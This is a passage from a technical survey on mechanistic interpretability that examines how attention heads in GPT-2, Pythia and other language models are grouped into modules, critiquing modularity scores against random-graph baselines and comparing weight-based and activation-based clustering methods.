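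Combining many runs handles these differences more thoroughly. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) ran Louvain 100 times on a network of language-model modules, counted how often each pair of nodes landed in the same community, and clustered the nodes by those counts. For heads, the same counts would also show which ones switch communities between runs. Neither version tests whether the communities are real, because every run uses the same links, including any that are there by chance.

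Every community spans at least eight of the 12 layers, so the algorithm hasn't simply cut the model into early, middle and late blocks. The spread doesn't by itself show that circuits run through the depth of the model, because 19 heads drawn at random would fall in about ten layers on average.

The grouping of the induction heads is better evidence. All five were in the same community of 30 heads in the main partition, and they stayed together in every run. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, all five would land together about once in 440 tries. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, also has the highest key-channel score of any writer into each of them. The links therefore contain real information about induction. The communities matched the IOI circuit less well. Name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 were grouped with the induction heads in every run, but the third name-mover,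 10.0, never was.

### Random graphs have communities too

A partition can group related heads even when the graph as a whole barely divides into communities. $Q$ is meant to measure how strongly the graph divides, but random graphs can also have a high $Q$.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) explain in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* why even a random graph can have high modularity. Links placed at random are slightly denser in some places than in others, and there are so many ways to divide a graph that some division will have nearly all of these denser places inside its groups. In a random graph of 200 nodes where 2% of pairs have a link, an arbitrary division into seven groups has about 8 links inside each group, while the best division has about 36.

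For a random graph with $N$ nodes in which each pair has a link with probability $p$, Guimerà and colleagues estimate the highest attainable modularity as

$$Q \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pN}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *When are networks truly modular?*, reach a different formula by borrowing results from the physics of disordered magnets:

$$Q \approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

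Wang's graph has $N = 133$ and $p = 717/8{,}778 \approx 0.082$, so $pN$ is about 10.9. The first formula gives 0.27 and the second gives 0.28. GPT-2 small's modularity of 0.283 is therefore very close to what these formulas predict for a random graph of the same size and density.

Both formulas are approximations. Guimerà and colleagues chose theirs to match two limiting cases and checked it against simulations. Reichardt and Bornholdt's assumes five communities of equal size. They also give a second, higher estimate, which repeatedly splits the graph in half for as long as $Q$ rises. For a graph of 128 nodes with 16 links each, the first method gives 0.227 and the second gives 0.262. For a graph like Wang's, the second method gives roughly 0.30 to 0.33, depending on whether the calculation corrects for density at each split.

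The real graph also differs from these random graphs in ways that have opposite effects on the expected value. Its links have weights, and uneven weights create more chance groupings for an algorithm to find. From Wang's totals, 391 links must have weight 1, 318 weight 2 and 8 weight 3. Including the spread of these weights in Reichardt and Bornholdt's calculation raises the expected value to about 0.30.

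Uneven degrees lower it. In a follow-up, Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, replace their formula with

$$Q \approx 0.97\,\frac{\langle\sqrt{k}\rangle}{\langle k\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over nodes. If every head had 11 links, this would give 0.29. If half had 4 and half had 18, it would give 0.275. Wang finds that many heads in layers 0 and 1 have an unusually large number of readers, so the degrees in the head graph are certainly uneven, although the size of the effect depends on the full list of degrees.

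| Graph | Q |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ten Louvain runs | 0.264 to 0.285 |
| Random, Guimerà and colleagues | 0.27 |
| Random, Reichardt and Bornholdt's main formula | 0.28 |
| The same calculation with Wang's link weights | about 0.30 |
| Random, repeated halving | about 0.30 to 0.33 |

Dividing a random graph can also produce a similar number of communities. In Reichardt and Bornholdt's calculation, a random graph's modularity is highest when it is divided into five communities, and almost as high with four.

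Wang tests individual head pairs against chance and compares ablations of the induction community with ablations of matched random heads, but does not report $Q$ for a random or rewired graph. The reported $Q$ is therefore not evidence for or against modularity in GPT-2 small's heads. The formulas describe the best possible division, and Louvain usually finds a slightly worse one, so it might score below 0.28 on comparable random graphs. Checking this requires running Louvain on those graphs.

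### The threshold changes Q

In *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), Fortunato and Barthélemy repeat the common rule of thumb that a $Q$ above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules, but they too insist on a comparison with random graphs. The rule is particularly risky for head graphs, because the researcher decides how many links they have.

If a stricter threshold halved the number of links in Wang's graph but left all 133 heads connected, Reichardt and Bornholdt's main formula would predict $Q \approx 0.41$ for a random graph. If a looser threshold doubled the original number of links, the formula would predict 0.19. Deleting links at random could therefore make the heads look more modular.

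Two head graphs can also differ in $Q$ because of the density and spread of their links, so each graph needs its own random baseline before they are compared. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds two kinds of weighted head graph, one for interactions that transform information and one for interactions that preserve it, and describes the second as having stronger community structure. The paper presents this analysis only as a supplement to its main evidence.

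The partition itself can also change. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns that modularity is extremely sensitive even to individual connections. With a threshold, a tiny difference in score can add or remove a link. Wang tested the estimate of spread used in the selection step by switching to another robust estimate, which kept 987 links, 986 of them among the original 1,051. This is reassuring about the choice of estimate, but it does little to test the choice of the 5% level.

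*Router Prior Bias* (2026) gives a better example of such a check. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. It links experts that are active together. The main analysis keeps the strongest 10% of links, and the robustness checks repeat it at 5%, 15% and 20%, with other seeds and with Leiden in place of Louvain. An equivalent check for heads would vary the false discovery rate and, at each setting, report the ARI with the main partition and how far $Q$ exceeds its random baseline.

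### A null that keeps the layers

A random graph in which any two heads can connect is too simple a baseline for a transformer. Heads in the same layer can't be linked, and links are spread unevenly across layers. A group of very early and very late heads may be denser than average just because exceptional pairs are more common between distant layers. An algorithm could then find communities that reflect only which layers the heads are in.

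Modularity doesn't correct for this. Its expected link weight between heads $i$ and $j$ is $k_i k_j/2m$, and *An Approach for Detecting Dynamic Communities in Social Networks* (2022) points out that this assumes every node can interact with every other. $Q$ therefore penalizes a community for missing links between heads in the same layer, which can't exist.

Rewiring the real graph gives a fairer comparison. Pick two links, from head A to head B and from head C to head D, and exchange their ends, so that A now connects to D and C to B. Every head keeps its number of incoming and outgoing links. Three restrictions make the null suitable for heads:

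- Exchange ends only when A and C are in the same layer, or B and D are. The number of links between each pair of layers then stays the same, so no link can run backwards or within a layer.
- Exchange only links of equal weight, so that each head keeps its total link weight.
- Reject any exchange that would create a second link between the same two heads.

After many thousands of exchanges, little of the original graph should remain except the properties the rules preserve. The next step is to make perhaps 1,000 such graphs, run the same algorithm on each with the same number of seeds, and count how many have a $Q$ at least as high as the real graph's. This follows the logic of Filan and colleagues' shuffled networks, with the layers and degrees held fixed.

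A randomly initialized model would not serve the same purpose. Its head pairs are at the chance level, so Wang's selection step should leave very few links, and sparse graphs have a high $Q$ regardless of where they come from.

If GPT-2 small's head graph had higher modularity than the rewired graphs, its heads would have community structure that their degrees and layers could not explain. Otherwise, the five communities might still be useful candidates for ablation, but calling them modules would require evidence about what they do.

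### Modules too small to find

Maximizing $Q$ can also hide modules that exist. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. Every node is linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The obvious division into 30 groups scores $Q = 0.876$, but merging neighbouring groups into pairs scores a higher 0.888.

This happens because $Q$ compares the number of links between two groups with the number expected by chance, which is less than one for two small groups in a large network. A single link then exceeds the expected number, so merging the groups raises $Q$. If each group has one link to the other and one to the rest of the network, merging them raises $Q$ when each has fewer than $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links, where $L$ is the number of links in the whole graph. This limit can rise as far as $L/4$ if the groups have more outside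 links.

For Wang's 717 links, the limit starts at about 19 internal links. The core of the induction circuit, head 4.11 and the five induction heads, includes two pairs of heads that share a layer, so it can have at most 13. Even a perfectly connected core would be too small for $Q$ to separate reliably from a similar neighbour. Counting the weights raises both numbers, but the core still falls below the limit unless its links are heavier than average. It is therefore unsurprising that the induction heads turned up in a group of 30, and we can't tell from $Q$ whether that group is one module or several.

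The problem is probably worse in larger models because they have far more links. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the community with the most induction heads contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. A community that large is hard to think of as a module for one skill.

A common remedy is to multiply the expected link weight by a resolution parameter $\gamma$. Wang uses the default of 1, and higher values produce smaller communities. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato found in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) that low values merge small groups and high values split large ones. If a network's groups differ greatly in size, there may be no single value that avoids both errors. The functional groups in GPT-2 small probably do vary in size, since the IOI circuit has 26 heads and the induction core has six.

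Other remedies change the measure or the weights. The constant Potts model compares the links in a group with a fixed density instead of an expectation that depends on the whole network. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) notes that this model is formally free of the resolution limit, but argues that the formal definition doesn't cover the whole problem. The researcher also still has to choose the density. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) adds that suitable link weights can make much smaller communities detectable. This favors weighting links by their composition scores, because Wang's count of channels gives a pair of heads that barely passed in one channel the same weight as a pair that passed by a wide margin. The simplest precaution is to run the algorithm again inside each community and test the pieces against rewired graphs.

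### Heads that belong to two communities

Louvain can't place the induction heads in both of their circuits, but comparing divisions that score almost equally well can reveal some of the overlap. Reichardt and Bornholdt say that two communities overlap when part of one could move to the other without making the division worse. Heads that switch communities between Louvain runs are therefore candidates for membership in both.

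Clique percolation, an older method, lets a node belong to several communities. It looks for small sets of nodes that are all linked to each other, such as triangles, and joins two triangles when they share a link. Two heads in the same layer can't appear in one triangle, but they can belong to the same community through joined triangles.

Researchers can also cluster the links instead of the heads. Each link goes into one community, and a head belongs to every community that contains one of its links. This suits attention heads because their channels can serve different purposes. For instance, the links that carry the S-inhibition heads' output into head 9.6's queries could fall in one community and its other links in another. Overlapping methods can fit chance patterns in the graph even more easily than Louvain can, so their results need the same comparison with rewired graphs.

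## Finding the heads and directions that many modules share

Some heads connect to so many others that they don't clearly belong to any one community. A few directions of the residual stream also make modules hard to separate, because most heads read from them or write to them. Researchers have ways to look for both the shared heads and the shared directions.

### How one stream carries separate signals

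A 768-dimensional stream has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If head A writes along one random direction and head B reads along another, B typically picks up about 3.6% of A's signal, which is small enough to ignore. But if 143 other heads all wrote equally strong signals along random directions, their combined interference at B would be about $\sqrt{143/768}$, or 43% of the strength of one signal. Random directions are therefore not good enough when many heads write at once.

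Training separates many pairs of heads more than chance would. Wang calls a pair avoidant if its composition score is at least two standard deviations below chance, which means that the later head reads mostly from directions that the earlier one doesn't write to. In GPT-2 small, 65% of pairs are avoidant in the value channel, 34% in the key channel and 27% in the query channel, compared with 2% in a randomly initialized copy. In Pythia-160m, most pairs already scored above chance for keys and queries after 1,000 training steps, but only 7% were avoidant in the value channel. That share rose to 63% by the end of training.

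Attention heads still overlap more than random subspaces would. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures this overlap with the projection kernel (PK), which is roughly the number of dimensions that two heads' 64-dimensional subspaces share, regardless of the strength of each direction. Two random subspaces of this size would share $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the average overlap between matrices of the same type (queries with queries, outputs with outputs and so on) was 7.65. Attention outputs are also concentrated in fewer directions than other activations. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that only 74.7% of the singular values of the attention output exceeded 1% of the largest one, while all of them did for MLP outputs and the residual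 stream.

Heads that attend to the same token can still carry different information from it. In the layer where one query piece directs several heads to recent tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads tended to read from different subspaces. This would let the group copy more of the previous token's stream than a single head could. But they describe the effect as very weak, and most of the heads' OV matrices overlapped about as much as random matrices do.

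### Narrow channels between heads

A composition score averages over all the directions of two heads, so it can miss a strong connection that uses only one of them. If a writer and a reader each spread their strength evenly over 64 directions and share exactly one, their composition score rises from the chance level of 0.036 to only about 0.039. This increase is easy to miss because scores vary much more than this between trained pairs. Scoring the writer's shared direction by itself gives 0.125.

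Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found these channels in GPT-2 small by splitting each head's matrix into its 64 singular components, each with one read direction and one write direction. Before the split, pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. After the split, component 2 of the S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average component when paired with the name-mover head 9.9. The duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two of its components.

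To test whether the model uses these channels, they removed one component at a time and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component of an S-inhibition head usually reduced this preference by 7% to 14%, though removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. They also tested keeping only one component in each S-inhibition head. The preference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components that scored highest with head 9.9, and to 0.04 when they kept the ones with the largest singular values. The component with the largest singular value in a head is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for a given connection.

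In another intervention, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its channel direction. Multiples at one end of the range made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and multiples at the other end made it avoid the second. Random heads and other components had no such effect. The signal therefore encodes the position of the name to avoid, regardless of what the name is.

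Changing attention in one head doesn't guarantee a change in the model's answer, so the researchers also copied the inhibition channel's contents between nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimized specifically for this task did somewhat better, at 111.5% and 45%.

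The model also uses the inhibition channel outside the IOI task. On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating an item. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that name several objects, then name all but one of them again, and the model must supply the missing one. By varying three inhibition components together, they could steer head 9.9 to each object in turn. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. Setting the components to the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. So the channel has a limited capacity, which any tasks using it at the same time would have to share.

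Merullo and colleagues found no comparable channel for key composition. They looked at previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, which are strongly linked by Wang's undecomposed score, but no single component stood out. A plausible reason is that this signal has to carry much more information. A duplicate signal can be a yes or no, and an inhibition signal can be a position, but the signal from head 4.11 has to identify which of about 50,000 tokens came before. The connection may be strong overall but spread weakly across many directions, so a search for narrow channels would miss one of the best-understood connections in the model.

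Later work supports the general idea. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also reports low-dimensional signals between GPT-2 heads that affect the IOI task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies the same decomposition to QK matrices and splits each head's input into the parts written by each earlier component.

The largest test is *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), which studies heads in Llama-70B that pick out list items meeting a condition, such as a profession. With only selected components of these heads' QK matrices, the causality score was 0.766 on familiar cases and 0.752 on new ones. This is good evidence that narrow subspaces matter in a much larger model, but it is weaker evidence about which earlier heads wrote what the filter heads read. Llama also encodes position by rotating queries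 and keys (rotary encoding), so no single QK matrix fully describes where a head attends, which is why Merullo and colleagues left out the query and key channels of such models.

### Hub heads

Narrow channels are a reason to expect separate modules in the same stream. Hubs are a reason to expect trouble. Yamagiwa and colleagues find hubs by a kind of vote. Each earlier head votes for the later head whose input subspace overlaps most with its output, and the vote counts for as much as the overlap. The inlet score of head $h$ is the total of its votes:

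$$\text{inlet}(h) = \sum_{h' \text{ earlier}} \text{PK}(h', h)\;\mathbb{1}[h \text{ is the best match for } h'].$$

Conversely, an earlier head's outlet score counts the later heads whose input overlaps more with its output than with any other earlier head's output. Both scores have separate versions for queries, keys and values.

Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small has the highest inlet score for values and the highest outlet score for keys. Its value matrix reads where many earlier heads write, and its output lies where many later heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues classified it from its attention as an Identity Head, one that attends mostly to its own position. On average it puts 36% of its attention there, compared with about 3% for uniform attention and 97% for head 0.3, the strongest Identity Head, so it is a weak example of the type.

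Head 4.7's connections suggest that it acts as a relay, collecting information at a position and rewriting it for later heads. But as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, the residual stream already carries earlier outputs to later heads, so it isn't clear what a relay would add. Being in the middle of the model also makes it easier for head 4.7 to score well in both directions. It can receive votes from 48 earlier heads and 84 later ones, while a head in layer 1 can receive only 12 from earlier heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried dividing the scores by the number of possible voters, but this inflated the inlet scores of early heads.

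Wang's graph has a different set of hubs, the heads in layers 0 and 1 that broadcast to many later readers. The middle and later layers contain mostly receivers. The broadcasts are still selective. Layer 0 heads tend to be avoidant with heads in layers 1 to 7 but couple strongly with heads in layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding.

The two lists differ partly because PK doesn't account for how strong each direction is, while Wang compares each pair only with pairs the same number of layers apart. A head that is a hub by both measures is a safer candidate than one that is a hub by only one. Neither study ablated its hubs to test whether many modules depend on them.

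### Directions that most heads use

Hubs can also be directions. Wang's reader-writer PCA looks for them by pooling the weights of every head. Let $X$ be any matrix through which the model reads from or writes to the stream: the query, key, value and output matrices of each head, plus the embedding, the positional embedding and the unembedding. GPT-2 small has 579 of them. The pooled matrix is

$$S = \sum_X \frac{X X^{\top}}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

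Dividing by $\|X\|_F^2$ makes each matrix count equally. For a unit direction $v$, $v^{\top} S v$ is the total squared coupling between $v$ and all these matrices, so the eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the heads use most. This is the same calculation that ordinary PCA does on activations, but it needs only the weights and leaves out the MLP neurons.

Wang takes the ten leading directions and keeps the two with the highest ratio of positional to token content. This ratio is the direction's squared coupling with the positional embedding divided by its squared coupling with the token embedding. He favors positional content because induction requires the model to find the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Pythia models use rotary encoding and have no positional embedding, so for them he estimates positional content from average activations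 on random tokens. The Pythia results therefore do not come from weights alone.

Wang deletes the two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding. He then gives the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The drop in loss from the first block to the second measures in-context copying. The table gives the share of this drop that each deletion eliminates, then the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats. Every method deletes two dimensions.

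| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Positional PCA | Activation PCA | Outlier coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / +1.6 | 31.3% / +0.4 | 87.4% / +7.0 | 57.5% / +4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / +3.4 | 2.3% / +0.1 | 88.5% / +7.7 | 71.2% / +5.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / +1.3 | 2.0% / +0.0 | 86.6% / +3.4 | −19.0% / +1.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / +8.1 | 32.1% / +4.2 | 42.0% / +3.8 | 35.4% / +2.4 |
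| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / +9.7 | 87.9% / +6.5 | 78.0% / +7.2 | 83.5% / +6.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / +8.6 | 68.1% / +9.3 | 84.5% / +8.2 | 36.5% / +8.4 |

The outlier coordinates are the two coordinates with the largest activations, and positional PCA takes the two main directions of the positional matrix. In the six models included, deleting two random dimensions destroyed at most 3% of copying and raised text loss by at most 0.2 nats. Wang left out a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because random deletions alone destroyed 60% to 98% of its copying.

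These directions clearly matter for copying, but it is much more doubtful that they form a selective channel for it, because deleting them also does so much damage to the prediction of ordinary text. A rise in loss of 1.3 nats divides the probability of the correct next token by about 4 on average, and a rise of 9.7 nats divides it by more than 16,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models can barely predict text at all after the deletion, which would be enough to stop them from copying.

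The two GPT-2 models whose loss on ordinary text rose least give better evidence. Deleting the outlier coordinates stopped GPT-2 small from copying, raising its loss on the copy from 0.25 to 11.89, while its loss on the first random block rose only from 12.56 to 12.84. In GPT-2 large, the deletion raised loss on ordinary text more than in GPT-2 small (by 1.8 nats against 1.3) but did not reduce the measured copying benefit. General damage alone therefore doesn't explain why GPT-2 small stopped copying.

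Pythia-6.9B provides some evidence of this kind, since the outlier deletion did about as much overall damage but destroyed only 36.5% of copying. But in Pythia-2.8B, positional PCA destroyed slightly more copying with much less overall damage. First-block loss also rose by 2.8 to 4.0 nats in all three Pythia models, which indicates broader damage.

For comparison, freezing the outputs of the 30-head induction community in GPT-2 small removed 94.7% of copying while raising text loss by only 0.51 nats, so the heads are a more selective target than the two directions. This makes sense because reader-writer PCA starts by looking for directions that heads throughout the model use. Copying most likely depends on a shared positional signal that other abilities also need. To show that the two directions form a selective channel, Wang would have to find another ability that survives deleting them,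 and compare this deletion with others that raise text loss by the same amount.

### What to do with a hub

If we remove the link between the two triangles $abc$ and $def$ from the earlier example, the division into triangles has $Q = 0.5$. If we then add a hub linked to all six nodes, the best division has $Q \approx 0.22$, and the hub can join either triangle for the same score. The hub's module then depends on the order in which Louvain visits the nodes.

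Keeping hubs in the graph is the simplest choice, and it is reasonable as long as nobody reads much into where they land. The participation coefficient helps to identify them after clustering:

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2,$$

where $k_{ic}$ is the link weight from head $i$ to community $c$. It is 0 for a head whose links all go to one community and 0.5 for the hub between the triangles. With five communities, the highest possible value is 0.8. A partition should come with these values, so that readers can see which parts of the boundary are arbitrary.

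Removing hubs before clustering gives sharper boundaries, but they apply only to the remaining heads. If every head in layers 0 and 1 were removed, the partition would cover only 120 of the 144 heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues find that the output of head 4.11 overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads, so a rule that removes heads with strong outgoing connections could remove the previous-token head that induction needs. The remaining induction heads might look like a clean module but could not do induction by themselves. Removing hubs also makes the graph sparser, so they need to be removed from the rewired graphs too.

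Letting modules overlap better represents heads that do several jobs. Name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 are good candidates for shared membership. On repeated random text, Yamagiwa and colleagues gave them induction scores of 0.44 and 0.46, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 for the five main induction heads. The third name-mover, 10.0, was not in their top ten. This fits Wang's partition, where only 9.6 and 9.9 join the induction heads, and suggests that the algorithm detected a real second role. When two modules share heads, ablating either module also damages the other, so the shared heads need a separate ablation. A true hub may end up in every module, in which case its membership does not indicate what it does.

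The remaining option is to cluster directions, so that different parts of one head can go to different modules. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) partly does this. It starts from a subspace that affects the model's answer, then measures how strongly each head's query weights read from it. For GPT-2 small, a full graph of singular components would have about 39 million possible links in each channel, but random directions in 768 dimensions would give only about one link with a cosine above 0.2. However, a threshold that keeps only strong links between single components would work best for narrow channels like inhibition, and could drop the connection from head 4.11 to the induction heads. A direction graph is therefore useful for re-examining heads that fall between modules, but is a poor replacement for the head graph.

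## Clustering heads by what they do on real inputs

Graphs built from the weights show only possible routes between heads. To find heads that behave alike in practice, researchers run the model on many inputs, record some property of each head, and cluster the heads by that property. The clusters depend heavily on the property, which can be where a head attends, how well its attention fits a known pattern, when it focuses, what it outputs, or how it developed during training.

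### Comparing attention patterns

The oldest approach compares heads by where they attend. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, but its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. For each pair of heads, Clark and colleagues summed a distance between the two attention distributions over all tokens $t$:

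$$d(H_i, H_j) = \sum_t \text{JS}\big(H_i(t), H_j(t)\big), \qquad \text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P_x \ln\frac{P_x}{M_x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q_x \ln\frac{Q_x}{M_x},$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two heads attend identically and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when they never attend to the same token.

They then plotted the 144 heads on a flat map that preserved these distances as well as possible. Several clear clusters appeared, many matching behaviours that Clark and colleagues had already identified. Heads in the same layer were often close together. The communities Wang found from GPT-2 small's weights could hardly show this pattern, because that graph has no links between heads in the same layer. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) replaced the map with an algorithm that clusters the heads automatically.

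A distance summed over all tokens can badly understate the difference between heads, because heads appear to do nothing on many tokens. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of the attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a piece of text. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends there when its function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Suppose two heads with unrelated functions both put 90% of their attention on the separator and the remaining 10% on different tokens. Their divergence is only 0.07, a tenth of the maximum. In GPT-style models, the first token of the text usually receives this attention instead, and the problem is just as bad.

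Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, avoided this by looking only at the tokens that matter for one task. They gave models sequences such as AAABAAA, with words in place of the letters, and asked for the next element (here B). They used eight such patterns, each with seven visible elements. For every head, they measured the attention from the end of the prompt to the seven elements, averaged it over 25 examples of each pattern, and rescaled the seven values to sum to one. They then subtracted each position's average over the eight patterns, which removes any fixed tendency to attend to, say, the last element. The resulting 56 numbers per head describe how its attention shifts from pattern to pattern.

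The distance between two heads is $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation of their 56 numbers. Average-linkage clustering starts with each head on its own and keeps merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. Pinier and colleagues stopped merging at a distance of 0.50, so they chose a cutoff instead of the number of clusters.

Pinier and colleagues started with the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs best matched brain recordings of people doing the same task. These heads formed clusters of nine, seven and four. The nine "novelty" heads attended to the element that occurs only once in a sequence, and the seven "repetition" heads attended to repeated elements. When the researchers clustered the top 20 heads separately in each of 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they found a novelty-like profile in all 17 and a repetition-like profile in 13.

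That is good evidence that the profiles recur, but weaker evidence that there are two distinct kinds of head. Across heads, similarity to one profile correlated at −0.83 with similarity to the other, so the profiles look more like opposite ends of one scale. Llama-3.1-70B also has 5,120 heads, and clustering 20 that resemble brain activity doesn't show how the rest divide.

Heads with the same profile also did not necessarily have the same function. In every model, the novelty-like heads tended to attend where people looked, yet removing them did less damage on average than removing random heads. The heads that contributed most to correct answers often attended to the same unrepeated element. Rescaling may partly explain this, because a head with 1% of its attention on the sequence can get the same profile as a head with 90%.

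### Scoring heads against templates

Researchers can also decide in advance which behaviours to look for. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, scores each head against six templates: attention to the first token, the previous token, the current token ("self"), the tokens two to five places back, an earlier copy of the current token (duplicate-token), and the token that followed that copy (induction). The score, called selectivity, compares the attention on the target with what uniform attention would give:

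$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions. A head gets the label of its highest score, provided that this score is at least 30. With 256 tokens and one target, a score of 30 means that about 12% of the head's attention is on the target.

That would follow if Xu had used the formula as written, but the formula can't give more than 255 for such a text, and Xu reports previous-token scores in the millions. The actual calculation must have divided by something much smaller, probably the attention the head actually gives to other positions. A head with 98% of its attention on the first token, 1% on the induction target and 1% spread over everything else would then get an induction score of about 250, far above the threshold, even though it barely attends to the target.

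Many heads attend mostly to the first token, and labelling them by this behaviour hides any second role they have. In Pythia 410M and the models with about a billion parameters, at least 70% of heads get this label. For these models, Xu therefore takes one template at a time and selects every head that scores above a threshold on it, even if the head scores higher on another template. The number of heads selected still depends on the threshold, and Pythia 1B has six induction heads at a threshold of 30 but three at 50.

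The same problem arises in GPT-2 small, where a cutoff of 0.5 on Yamagiwa and colleagues' induction scores would hide the second role of name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9. Keeping each head's full list of scores and clustering the lists is safer. K-means can cluster heads on any set of measurements. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies it to attention-head features in two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. With three clusters, one group in ESM-3 has 99 heads spread from layer 0 to layer 47, and another has only seven.

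Template scores take little compute and are easy to interpret, and they're probably the best place to start for induction and previous-token heads. But they can only detect behaviours that somebody has already described.

### Xu's co-activation recipe

If heads work together, we might expect them to become active on the same inputs. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tests this idea on Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, and on OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which have 256 each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, and the other two are ordinary "dense" models. The recipe adapts a method for grouping the features of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many rarely active features:

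1. Run the model on 2,000 texts. At one position in each text, record the largest attention weight of every head. A high value means that the head is focused on a single token, no matter which.
2. Find each head's median over the 2,000 texts. Set its state $s_i$ to $+1$ where it is above the median and to $-1$ elsewhere.
3. Fit a pairwise Ising model to the states, which gives a coupling $J_{ij}$ for every pair of heads.
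4. Apply spectral clustering to the absolute couplings $|J_{ij}|$, with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 clusters.
5. Keep the number of clusters that agrees best with the template labels, as measured by the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

The median split puts every head at $+1$ on half of the texts, so a head that is always sharply focused doesn't look connected to everything.

The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. It assigns each combination of states a probability

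$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is head $i$'s own tendency towards $+1$. Fitting it exactly would mean summing over $2^{128}$ combinations for Pythia alone. Xu instead predicts each head's state from all the others with a logistic regression, using the fact that

$$\ln\frac{P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j} J_{ij}\, s_j.$$

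Each pair gets two estimates, one from each head's regression, and the recipe averages them.

This model is useful because it can separate direct links from indirect ones. Suppose heads A and B each match the state of head C on 90% of texts but are otherwise unrelated. A and B will then match on 82% of texts, which looks like a strong link, but an Ising model that includes C gives the pair a coupling of 0.

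This refinement didn't help in practice. When Xu replaced the couplings with mutual information, a simpler measure of how well one head's state predicts another's, the clusters for the two dense models agreed about twice as well with the template labels. Xu suggests this is because the median split already removes the differences in how often heads are active, which the Ising model would otherwise correct for. The published results still use the Ising model so that they can be compared with the work on autoencoder features.

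Two other choices affect which heads count as linked. Because the method takes absolute values, two heads that focus on opposite sets of texts are linked as strongly as two that focus on the same texts. The method also uses each head's maximum attention weight, which can be near 1 when a head attends mostly to the first token, so $+1$ may mean that the head is idle. In models where most heads attend mostly to the first token, some of the co-activation likely comes from heads that are idle at the same time.

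The recipe is also partly supervised. Xu uses the labels to choose the number of clusters, though not to compute the couplings. The labels also influence which cluster is tested by ablation, because Xu's selection rule favours clusters whose labelled heads share a label. Someone without labels would need another way to make both choices.

### How well the clusters match known types

The table shows the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the clusters and the template labels. The synthetic texts are random sequences in which a pair of tokens A B appears once and A appears again later, after which the model should predict B. The natural texts are real passages, examined at positions where the correct next token has already appeared earlier in the passage.

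| Model | Synthetic texts | Natural texts |
|---|---|---|
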